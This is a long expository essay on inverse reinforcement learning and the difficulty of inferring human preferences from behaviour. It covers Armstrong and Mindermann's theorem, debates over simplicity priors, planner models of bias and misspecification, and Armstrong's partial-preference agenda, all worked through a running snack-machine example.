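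*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the paper's two authors, calls such accounts *prediction-identical*. It compares them with a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, but the choice between them doesn't matter because physicists can use either one for their predictions. The choice between sets of preferences matters a great deal, because a machine that maximises one set will behave very differently from one that maximises the other.

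A commenter under the essay gives a less artificial example, in which someone drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. An observer might conclude that drinking coffee is a mistake, a habit the person would rather lose. Another might conclude that avoiding heroin is the mistake, since someone who tried it would be happy and act as though they wanted more. Both accounts can fit everything the person does, given the right model of the person's irrationality.

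The practical effect of the odds also depends on how the machine uses them, and a small difference in program length may decide whether it helps or harms Ruth. Suppose the machine considers only R and −R, with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of R, and maximises their probability-weighted average. That average is 8/9 R − 1/9 R = 7/9 R, so the machine acts exactly as if it were certain of R. If the program for the reversed pair is instead one bit shorter than the other, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of −R, the average is −1/3 R, and the machine does the worst it can for Ruth.

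The value of c therefore matters, and "comparable" can be misleading. Forty characters of ordinary code take 320 bits, and under a simplicity prior a gap of even 100 bits means odds of about 10³⁰ to 1. If the intended pair were shorter than its rivals by that much, the prior would find it with near certainty. Proposition 7 limits how much shorter the intended pair can be than the degenerate ones, but does not show that the degenerate ones are shorter.

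### The conjecture

To conclude that favoring simplicity misleads the observer, Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim, Conjecture 9, which states that the intended pair is not close to being the shortest pair compatible with a human policy. The paper's "informal simplicity theorem" includes this unproven claim, because it describes degenerate pairs as *less* complex than a reasonable pair. They acknowledge that their arguments for the claim are mostly qualitative, and point out that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem.

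They begin with how detailed human irrationality is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, an effect called *anchoring*. A reasonable account of a person has to quantify this effect, explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and show how it varies from person to person. More generally, a planner-reward pair contains enough information to compute the person's regret in every situation, and for a reasonable pair these regret values would be very complicated.

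But all this detail might already be part of the behaviour. They also argue that which pairs are reasonable depends on who is judging. Joan Miller found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. Even within one culture, people disagree about the rational response to the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate standard decision theory. Some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their own values. A decomposition of Ruth's behaviour would therefore contain information about the person who made it that one could not get from the behaviour alone.

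Finally, they argue that philosophers have thought about rationality for thousands of years without producing a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour. Economists do have an explicit rule, *revealed preference*, which assumes that people choose rationally. But it implies that someone who fails at an achievable goal wanted to fail.

### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that none of this rules out what he called the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, which holds that no program that produces a person's behaviour is shorter than the one built from the intended pair. Suppose the shortest program that produces all of Ruth's behaviour runs her real planner on her real reward function. The indifferent pair needs a planner that produces her policy, and the shortest way to write one would be to include that program. The indifferent pair would therefore contain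 the intended pair plus a little extra code. Propositions 7 and 8 would still be true, but the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the intended one, so a search that started with the shortest programs would find the intended pair first.

Kokotajlo concluded that the arguments for Conjecture 9 don't establish that the intended pair is more complicated than the shortest program for human behaviour. The pair may be extremely complicated, but so is human behaviour. Extra information also doesn't necessarily make a program longer. The phrase "a million nines" contains the spelling of "nines", which the number it describes does not, yet the phrase is much shorter. Every way of generating a policy includes some information that the policy doesn't, such as which method is used.

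Armstrong answered by comparing two files, each compressed as far as possible. The first unpacks into a picture that stands for the policy and a second picture that is blank or nearly so. This file corresponds to the degenerate pairs, because their regret is the same number at every step. The second file corresponds to the intended pair and unpacks into the same picture of the policy and a large, intricate picture of the person's biases. If the picture of the biases is at least partly independent of the picture of the policy, the second file has to be bigger.

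A standard result about Kolmogorov complexity shows what is at stake here. Up to a fixed number of bits,

K(policy, biases) = K(policy) + K(biases | shortest program for the policy),

where the last term is the length of the shortest program that computes the biases when it has the shortest program for the policy as input. The intended pair determines both the policy and the biases, so it cannot be much shorter than this sum. Armstrong's argument works if the last term is large. On the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis it is close to zero, because the shortest program for the policy already contains the planner and the reward function. Kokotajlo complained that the comparison begs the question, and he was right, since the independence of the two pictures is the conjecture in another form.

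Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to compute the biases from the policy, but said that the claim needed support and that nobody had found one. The failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Nobody has the shortest program for a human being, so nobody has been able to look for the biases in it. A short program can also be almost impossible to find, since Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the length of the program and not on how long it would take to find. For example, a short program can print a million digits of π starting from the trillionth, but anyone who saw those digits would probably take them for noise.

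Shah offered a different reason for doubt. If N decompositions are about as complex as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the simplest looks like 1/N, which is close to zero. Kokotajlo objected that similar complexity is not the same complexity, and that a theory made by adding a pointless twist to a better one will always be longer. On a prior of 2^(−length), a rival that is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight, so it takes about a thousand such rivals to match the original. Shah's argument therefore depends on how many rivals there are at each length, and on whether they are the intended pair with a twist added. In the toy language, there is no more reason to call the greedy pair a twisted version of the giving-in pair than the reverse.

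### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo also argued that the paper proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by combining laws L with initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This decomposition has degenerate versions too. The initial conditions could be empty and the law could be "E happens", or the initial conditions could be the whole of E and the law could do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest way to generate E. The laws of physics, too, are complicated, contain information that a list of events doesn't, and haven't all been found. If these considerations defeat Occam's razor for preferences, he argued, they should defeat it for physics as well, a conclusion few philosophers of science would accept.

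Armstrong replied that physicists try to predict what happens, and that the equivalent task in studying a person is to predict the person's policy, where Occam's razor works well. Splitting the policy into a planner and a reward function is a further step. Even with unlimited data and computing, which would solve the physicists' problem, an observer of Ruth would still have to decide what she wants.

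But physicists also answer *counterfactual* questions, about what would have happened if something had been different. Kokotajlo's example was whether anyone would have launched nuclear weapons if the launch codes had been posted on the internet. If the law is "E happens", changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so posting the codes would have been harmless. Shah agreed that a decomposition chosen only for accuracy and low complexity would probably be useless for counterfactuals. If such a decomposition did work in physics, he would expect that to be because the universe really runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever the initial conditions. By contrast, he would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads that they were trying to maximise and that drove their behaviour.

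Two other commenters weakened the analogy further. One noted that the history of the universe contains many cases of the same laws acting on different conditions, whereas an observer sees Ruth's planner act on only one reward function. The other suggested treating a counterfactual as a prediction of what would happen next if the posting of the launch codes were added to the history so far. The observer can already use Ruth's policy to predict what she would do if the machine ran out of crisps or the fruit were free, but still doesn't know which snack would be better for her.

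The same difference explains a disagreement about reversed pairs. Armstrong said that Occam's razor cannot distinguish the intended pair from its negative. Kokotajlo replied that any theory can be inverted, with changes that cancel out, so if this were a problem, the razor would be useless everywhere. Proposition 8 supports a weaker claim than Armstrong's, since a small gap may still separate the two pairs. Kokotajlo's parallel also fails, because physicists who adopted an inverted theory would make the same predictions and come to no harm, while a machine that adopted an inverted reward function would work against Ruth.

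Simplicity seems to play some part when people judge each other's motives. Kokotajlo described someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and gives to ineffective charities. Genuine concern can explain this behaviour with enough excuses, but a wish to look generous explains it more simply, and many people would draw that conclusion. The example doesn't show that simplicity is enough, because the conclusion also depends on assuming that people are fairly competent at getting what they want. Without that assumption, the behaviour could equally come from someone who wants to look mean but is very bad at it.

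### Attempts to repair the prior

Armstrong said that excluding the three degenerate pairs by name would take only two bits of information, but that other pairs, almost as degenerate, would take their place. Excluding those too would take more information, and someone who kept going would end up defining the intended pair by hand.

Such pairs are easy to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann divide the situations in two with a simple rule, then use the indifferent pair for one half and the greedy pair for the other. This might describe Ruth as someone who takes fruit every morning whatever the rewards are, and takes crisps every evening because she wants them. In the toy language, the reward function CRISPS with the planner IF FRUIT HIGHEST describes someone like this in 12 bits (she also wants crisps in the morning, but never acts on it). Because of such mixtures, it doesn't help to require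 the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. Limiting the complexity of only one doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner.

Kokotajlo thought that a *speed prior*, which also penalises programs for running slowly, might suit a finite mind better. It would at least remove some strange candidates. For example, a very short but extremely slow program could in principle simulate an entire universe until some inhabitants happened to write down Ruth's policy, and then read it off.

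Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures in an appendix. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the programs, and the other adds the running time itself. The indifferent pair does equally well on both, since its planner never uses the reward function and runs as fast as the policy. The greedy pair seems to do worse. With ten snacks in the machine, its planner has to look up the reward for each one, and every lookup runs the policy again. On the logarithmic measure, ten runs score about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) higher than one, which means odds of 10 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this penalty by letting the planner read the program for the reward function. If the program has the standard form "check whether this is what π would do", the planner runs π once and takes that action. They only sketch this proof, and it needs the extra assumption that planners can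 read programs.

A speed prior might still favour the intended pair, if human brains are the fastest way to produce human behaviour. Kokotajlo raised this possibility without claiming it was true, and Shah said he felt little better about speed priors than about ordinary simplicity priors. A speed prior is unlikely to settle the question about Ruth's evenings, because the greedy pair and the giving-in pair both involve checking the same clock and choosing between the same snacks, which takes about the same time in each case.

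The result also depends on the choice of programming language. One could design a language in which the intended pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their informal theorem is false in such a language. They therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages, while noting that nobody knows exactly what makes a language reasonable. A less extreme change of language can also make one pair shorter relative to another. In prediction, such a fixed advantage rarely matters because enough data will overcome it, but here it is permanent because no data distinguishes one compatible pair from another.

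Even a small change to the toy language affects what the machine does. If we remove the word LOWEST, so that it has to be written as MINUS HIGHEST, five of the eleven shortest pairs become longer and six remain at 12 bits. On average, these six favour fruit in the morning and crisps in the evening, so a machine that weighted them equally would copy Ruth's habit, whereas with LOWEST in the vocabulary it had no preference. The change doesn't come from any new evidence about Ruth. It comes from a normative assumption the designer made in choosing the vocabulary, a very reasonable one, that people are more likely to pursue what they want than to avoid it.

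### How much of the result survives

Propositions 7 and 8 still hold for any policy and any c-reasonable language, and Kokotajlo accepted the constructions behind them. On their own, they show that the intended pair can never be much simpler than certain rival pairs that would make a machine behave badly. They don't show that it is more complex than those rivals, and if c is large, a simplicity prior could still favour it by overwhelming odds. The statement in the paper's abstract that a simplicity prior *cannot* distinguish the true decomposition from harmful ones therefore goes further than the proof.

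Conjecture 9 remains unproved, and the paper's arguments for it are weaker than they look. The complexity of human biases doesn't support it without a comparison to the complexity of human behaviour, and the failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule is little evidence about whether a short one exists. The argument from differing judgements is more promising. Suppose Ruth has 300 habits that people could reasonably class either as preferences or as lapses. Recording the classification of each habit takes 300 bits in total, unless a shorter rule generates the classifications. The greedy pair doesn't need this list, because it treats every habit as a preference. If there is no shorter rule, a simplicity prior will favour the greedy pair over the intended one by about 10⁹⁰ to 1.

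The shortest program for Ruth's behaviour might already contain such a rule, as the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis requires, but only if that program consists of a planner and a reward function. Shah's remark about what drives human behaviour is a good reason to doubt this, and Kokotajlo doubted it too. He expected the simplest program for a person to have many components, with no automatic division into a planner and a reward. People would then have to debate which components an AI should be faithful to and which it should try to surpass, and the answer might depend on philosophy. He said that in this sense Occam's razor is definitely insufficient. He therefore objects more to the paper's argument than to its conclusion.

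*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* takes the more radical view that an agent's preferences are an interpretation people choose for some purpose, not a fact about the agent. The interpretation feels like a fact because people instinctively interpret one another in much the same way. If this is right, there is no true decomposition for a simplicity prior to find. The difficulty arises even without this view, because a short program for Ruth's behaviour could include both her resolution and her craving without indicating which the machine should serve.

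How much information is needed to settle this depends on what the observer starts with. Armstrong thinks the decomposition is simple given a human understanding of other minds and complex without it. This leaves open whether a machine could acquire that understanding by learning about people in general.

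## Modelling human error by hand

Researchers who need a working system usually deal with the ambiguity by assuming a planner, a written model of how people turn wants into choices, including the mistakes they expect people to make. They then look for the reward function that best explains the choices under that planner. The simplest planner is noisy rationality. More elaborate ones include particular biases from psychology.

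### Three planners and the same three choices

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a family of planners that allows for two kinds of error. People can have false beliefs, and they can be *time-inconsistent*, which means that they make plans they later abandon. To model time-inconsistency, Evans and colleagues used *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward that arrives after a delay d counts for only

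1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value. A larger k means a more impatient person. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the same person prefers to wait when both sums are a month away. She changes her mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

To see how this affects an inference, suppose Ruth can also order her evening snack an hour ahead, with no way to change the order. An observer sees her take crisps from the machine at six twice and order fruit at five once. Crisps give her an immediate reward of 6. Fruit gives her nothing at first but makes her feel better an hour after she eats it. The observer considers whether that benefit is 3, which would make crisps better for her, or 12, which would make fruit better. Ruth chooses noisily, with β = 1.

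The first assumption is that she counts later rewards in full. If she wants fruit, it is worth 6 more to her than crisps, and she would take crisps at the machine only 0.25% of the time. If she wants crisps, she would take them 95% of the time and order fruit 5% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities of the three choices gives 4.3% if she wants crisps and 0.0006% if she wants fruit. The observer becomes almost certain that she wants crisps.

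Assume instead that she discounts with k = 2, with delays measured in hours. At the machine, the fruit's benefit of 12 is an hour away and counts for 12/3 = 4, which is less than the 6 she gets from crisps, so she would take crisps 88% of the time even if she wants fruit. At five o'clock, the crisps are an hour away and count for 6/3 = 2, while the fruit's benefit is two hours away and counts for 12/5 = 2.4. She would order fruit 60% of the time if she wants it, and 20% of the time if she wants crisps. Under these assumptions, the three choices support the hypothesis that she wants fruit.

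A third planner includes a false belief instead of discounting. Ruth thinks that the fruit in the machine is stale by evening and worth nothing, and that ordered fruit is fresh. She would then take crisps at the machine whatever she wants, so the observer learns nothing about her preferences from those two choices and must infer them from her order.

| Assumed planner | Probability of the three choices if she wants crisps | Probability if she wants fruit | Odds |
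|---|---|---|---|
| Counts later rewards in full | 4.3% | 0.0006% | 7,000 to 1 for crisps |
| Discounts with k = 2 | 20% | 46% | 2.4 to 1 for fruit |
| Thinks the machine's fruit is stale | 4.7% | 99% | 21 to 1 for fruit |

Evans and colleagues put a prior over the type of discounter, the value of k, the amount of noise and the person's beliefs, rather than assuming a single planner. They infer all of these together with the rewards. If the six combinations in the table start out equally likely, Ruth's choices make it 84% likely that she wants fruit.

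This works only if Ruth's real planner belongs to the family, and if the family is small enough for her choices to be informative. The family leaves out, for example, the planner that takes fruit in the morning and crisps in the evening whatever the rewards are. The method also makes a normative assumption by treating the undiscounted rewards as what Ruth really wants and her impatience as an error. Someone who thinks her wishes at six o'clock matter more than her wishes at five could move the discounting into the reward function. The predictions would stay the same, but the machine would give her crisps.

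In their own examples, a person walks through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch. On their model, either her choices are very noisy or she is a *naive* discounter, who doesn't foresee that she will give in. If she is a naive discounter, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. Beth has similar tastes but is a *sophisticated* discounter, who foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

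In another example, someone chooses the doughnut shop on two trips out of three. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, while a model without time-inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues asked 50 people which the person preferred, 54% chose the café. They count this as agreement with the model, but it is very close to an even split. They found better support in an experiment with 120 people who had seen the walker favour the café on earlier trips. Those people gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Both experiments used human judgement as the standard of correctness, and Evans and colleagues say the field should find alternatives.

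Other researchers have built planners for other kinds of error. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people who plan a little, act, and then plan again, which lets the system infer a goal even from a failed attempt. A known bias can even make the inference easier. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example in which a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whatever she wants, so her actions reveal nothing about her preferences. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can tell where that reward is.

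### The easy goal inference problem

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked in 2015 how much of this difficulty would remain with unlimited data and computing. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and an algorithm that can run for any length of time. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought this problem was wide open, and that even a version with a simple toy world and simple decisions would be very hard.

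The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is in the same position. Christiano explains why ordinary machine learning doesn't help. Developers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of Ruth only lets a machine imitate her. To do better than her, the machine has to discard some of her behaviour. The model of her mistakes determines which parts, so Christiano calls it "the main affair" and not an afterthought. Training for accuracy can't produce this error model, because the competing accounts of Ruth's evenings are equally accurate.

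Psychologists might write down the error model, but Christiano doubted that describing human imperfections would be easier than describing all of human behaviour. He also doubted that there is a good answer to what a "perfect" version of a person would do. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue for them. He thought progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

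He made an exception for narrow tasks, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example was driving from one place to another, as opposed to designing a city or running a company. Drivers make mistakes, but they usually end up where they wanted to go. Google Maps has since provided good evidence for the exception. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe its model of drivers' route preferences, which has 360 million parameters and was fitted to 110 million trips. The model improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of IRL.

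### How the wrong planner produces confidence

If the planner is wrong, more data can make the observer more confident in the wrong reward function. *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes three things an observer can get wrong about a person: which actions she could have taken, what she knew, and her long-term plan. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she enjoys the walk. Similarly, an observer who doesn't account for forgetting may infer that someone who keeps forgetting her password enjoys resetting it.

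They also ran a small simulation of procrastination. A writer has nine days to finish a tedious paper. A day of work lowers her utility by 1, finishing raises it by an unknown reward R, and R falls very slightly each day she waits. She finishes on the last possible day. The first model assumes that she is optimal apart from an unknown amount of noise. Since waiting gains her nothing, an optimal person would do the work on the first day or not at all, so the model treats each idle day as more evidence that R is less than 1. After six days it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally finishes, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returns to roughly its starting value.

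The second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, and never assigns a high probability to her not caring. A machine that used the first model and acted on day six, before the deadline, would have good reason to cancel the paper.

Long-term plans cause a related problem. Someone might do a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model that includes her goal could predict all of them, but if small errors elsewhere make it wrong on two days, it scores only 98%. A system trained for accuracy will then choose the first model, even though it is completely wrong about what she wants.

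One could object that the correct model would better predict finer details, such as which parts of the task she does most carefully. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable, but point out that models that left out the underlying mechanism have predicted better before. For example, linguists describe sentences as trees, but language models that treated text as a simple sequence predicted the next word better than models built on trees.

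### Learning the errors from data

If people can't list human errors correctly, a system might learn them instead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Of the twelve kinds of demonstrator, one was optimal, two were hyperbolic discounters (naive and sophisticated), one saw only nearby rewards, and two were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were noisy versions of these. The planner was a neural network that took a maze and a reward function as input and produced a policy. The researchers could therefore train the network on known rewards, or hold it fixed and adjust the rewards until its output matched the demonstrator's behaviour.

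They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that this could not work without further assumptions. They assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar mazes. This assumption still allows the reversed reward function, so they tried adding to it in two ways. In the first, they gave the system the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, trained the planner on those, and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In the second, they assumed that demonstrators are close to optimal. They trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

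The table gives the percentage of the maximum reward that a machine would earn by planning with the inferred rewards. The last column shows how many of the optimal demonstrator's actions each method predicted after the walls had moved. (Several moves are often equally good, so none of these scores is very high.)

| Method | Reward earned, average of all demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
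|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network trained to be noisily rational | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Learned planner, no such start | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 72% | 98% | 26% |

The method that predicted actions best was almost useless for inferring what the demonstrator wanted, while the most successful method at inferring this made the worst predictions. These results illustrate Christiano's argument. The network without a starting assumption could divide the behaviour between planner and rewards in any way, and nothing in its training favoured a sensible division.

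Learning the errors did help, since on average both successful methods beat the networks that used a fixed assumption. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate network instead of an exact planner was much larger than this benefit. Their figures support this only for demonstrators without noise, because an exact planner has no advantage unless its assumption is nearly right. The exact planner beat the method with known rewards on all six demonstrators without noise, including the biased ones, but lost on five of the six noisy ones and earned only 9% when the demonstrator was noisily rational.

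The extra assumptions are more doubtful for people than for simulations. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of consistent planning strong, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Assuming near-optimality rules out the reversed reward function, but it also favours the conclusion that Ruth likes crisps. Knowing the rewards for some tasks would help most, if somebody already knew what Ruth wanted on some evenings. The system could then learn how she goes wrong on those evenings and apply this to others, but somebody would first have to decide which snack was right.

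### How much a small error matters

Nobody will have a perfect planner, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result. They measured the planner's error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each choice's true probability to its assumed probability, averaged over the choices the person actually makes. It is zero when the assumed planner matches the true one.

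The discouraging result is for actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed planner, any set of observed actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the assumed planner by less than that tolerance in every situation, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible. The proof gives this person an odd tendency to favour exactly the actions in the data, such as turning the wheel by 12.31 degrees but not by 12.32. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, which seems right.

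The encouraging result is an upper bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the true and assumed planners.

If this holds, improving the planner steadily lowers the bound on the error in the inferred reward. The bound requires the logarithm of each choice's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with curvature at least c. Roughly, if raising a reward has begun to make a choice less likely, raising it further must not make that choice more likely again. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, and their experiments with simulated biases and with people playing a spacecraft-landing game were consistent with the optimistic picture. They also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

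The condition can fail for Ruth too, if she is a sophisticated discounter. Suppose again that k = 2 and that fruit is worth 12 to her an hour after she eats it. She can walk to the machine, or take the back stairs to the kitchen, where there is only fruit. If crisps are worth 3 to her, she walks to the machine because she knows she will resist them. If they are worth 6, she takes the back stairs because she knows she would give in. If they are worth 9, she prefers them to fruit even an hour ahead, so she walks to the machine again. As crisps become more valuable, she becomes less likely and then more likely to walk to the machine. This violates the condition, even though avoiding temptation is ordinary behaviour.

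Even when the condition holds, c may be very small. With two snacks and a single number for how much more Ruth likes crisps, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she takes crisps. If the possible reward functions include one that makes her take crisps 99.9% of the time, c is at most about 0.001 and the factor 2/c is at least 2,000. This is because small differences in behaviour correspond to large differences in reward when a choice is almost certain. If she takes fruit one evening in a hundred, the formula implies that crisps are worth 4.6 more to her than fruit, and if she takes it one evening in a thousand, 6.9 more. A change in fewer than 1% of her choices therefore changes the inferred preference by 2.3, as much as a change from taking crisps half the time to 91% of the time.

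More recent theoretical results are less encouraging. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions for how far behaviour may differ from the assumed planner before the error in the reward passes a given threshold, and concludes that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". This doesn't contradict the upper bound, because Hong and colleagues assume that the correct planner would identify the reward and add the curvature condition, while Skalse and Abate determine all the misspecification that the standard planners can tolerate.

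In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that nobody will realistically eliminate misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They also report that Chan and colleagues found large errors in experiments that assumed the wrong bias, but smaller ones as the assumed bias came closer to the truth. Better psychological models therefore seem worth having, although there is no general guarantee that they will be accurate enough.

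### People who are still learning

People make some errors because they are inexperienced. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who doesn't yet know what she likes, such as a film-watcher who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who assumes she is already choosing well will misread her early choices.

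They analyse two assumptions about how such a person improves. The weaker one is that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, where the same options are available every time, the observer can then find her best option by simply assuming that she wants whatever she chose last. The total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than her own total loss while learning. But the observer cannot always recover how much she likes each option. If Ruth tries everything in the machine and then settles on apples, her behaviour shows that she likes apples best, but not whether pears were a close second.

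The stronger assumption is that she keeps choosing noisily, with a fixed β, while her estimates of the rewards converge to the true values. The observer can then infer the full reward function from how often she chooses each option, provided the sum of all the rewards is fixed.

Both assumptions seem reasonable for someone trying new films or snacks, because she gets prompt feedback and has little reason to persist with something she dislikes. They don't cover errors that people keep making despite experience. If Ruth has been giving in to crisps for ten years, either assumption implies that she has finished learning and that crisps are what she wants.

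### Several imperfect people

An observer may also be able to combine evidence from people who make different mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilistic model of error with a limit on each demonstrator's regret, which is how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. Someone has to set these limits. The method then keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within them.

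Suppose the office adds an afternoon snack, and Ruth and two colleagues have the same tastes. Each of them takes crisps once a day and fruit the other two times. Ruth takes crisps in the evening, one colleague in the afternoon and the other in the morning. If the snack they want at each time is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, there are eight possible reward functions. If we also assume that nobody loses more than 1 a day, only one remains, in which they all want fruit every time. The method recovers exactly what they want, even though none of them always chooses fruit.

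Kim and colleagues prove general versions of this. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining reward functions, and if the demonstrators are varied enough, the set can narrow towards the right reward function even when none of them is close to optimal. They also construct cases where their method has almost no error but two standard methods, one based on noisy rationality and the other on ranking the demonstrators, still have substantial error. Experiments with mazes and language model training were consistent with their theory.

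The result depends on the declared limits. If the limit in the example is 2 a day instead of 1, five of the eight reward functions remain, including the one on which everybody wants crisps every time. If it is 0, none remain. Kim and colleagues assume that the limits are generous enough not to exclude the truth, but regret depends on the reward function that the observer is trying to find, so setting the limits requires another way to estimate regret. This may be possible for robot operators, whose skill an examiner can test on tasks with a known goal. It is much harder for snacks, and the assumption that colleagues share the same tastes is even harder to defend.

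### Inferring preferences and beliefs together

Economists' models of sequential choice, known as *dynamic discrete choice* models, aim to recover people's beliefs as well as their preferences. Rawat and Rust explain that these models usually assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs, and that each option also carries a random extra reward that the person can see but the observer cannot. The noisy-rationality formula follows if these extra rewards are independent and have a Gumbel distribution.

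A good fit gives little support to these assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that if every option has some chance of being chosen, we can set the reward for each option equal to the logarithm of that chance. A noisily rational agent with this reward function reproduces the behaviour perfectly without considering the future. To identify a single reward function, the method has to fix something in advance, as the economists did with the cost of replacing a bus engine. It also assumes that the person's expectations match what really happens next, which would exclude a Ruth with false beliefs about the fruit. If the person actually chooses in a different way, the method still produces a single reward function, but it may not describe what the person wants.

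The random extras also change what the noise means. Most work on IRL counts it as a mistake when Ruth takes the snack with the lower estimated reward. In the economists' model she never makes that kind of mistake, because if she takes the crisps, something the observer couldn't see made them the better choice that evening.

Both interpretations give the same predictions, but they can lead to different conclusions about what would be good for people. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market that estimated people's preferences and then simulated lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on petrol. In the simulation, the change made most Danes better off, raised more revenue and reduced pollution. If some of the purchases used to estimate those preferences were mistakes, the forecasts of which cars people would buy could still be accurate, but the claim that most Danes would be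 better off could be wrong.

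## Formal definitions of preference that use a person's thoughts

Ruth may think "I'll regret this" as she reaches for the crisps, or she may think "I've been looking forward to these all day". Her purchases are the same either way, but the two thoughts suggest different preferences. Stuart Armstrong has tried to define preference using such thoughts. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he explains that his research agenda grew out of the theorem he had proved with Mindermann. The theorem shows that assumptions are needed, and he looked for them in people's thoughts, where they imagine parts of the world and label outcomes as good or bad.

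The agenda aims to turn one person's thoughts into one utility function. Armstrong's earlier *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* had much the same aim. It leaves out conflicts between different people, which it treats as the easier case. His procedure collects the person's judgements, sorts them, adjusts their weights to reflect her opinions of them, and combines the results. Every step of the procedure requires normative assumptions.

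### Collecting the judgements

A *partial preference* is a judgement that one situation is better than another, made inside a small mental model that leaves out most of the world. Armstrong's example is someone who would rather see a film with a friend than alone. Her model contains little besides the film, herself and the friend. In *A theory of human values* he counts any judgement made within such a model as a partial preference, including the judgement that an action was a mistake or that someone is to be feared, so "I'll regret this" and "crisps would be lovely" both count.

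This is surprisingly hard to state formally. In *Partial preferences and models*, Armstrong divided the variables that describe a world into a foreground y, which the person is thinking about, and a background z, which she isn't. Preferring y₊ to y₋ then meant that

y₊ + z is a better world than y₋ + z, for every z.

Taken literally, Ruth's thought that fruit is better than crisps would apply to every possible background, including ones where she is allergic to fruit. Armstrong later listed this definition among "two failed attempts" in *Toy model piece #4* and revised it.

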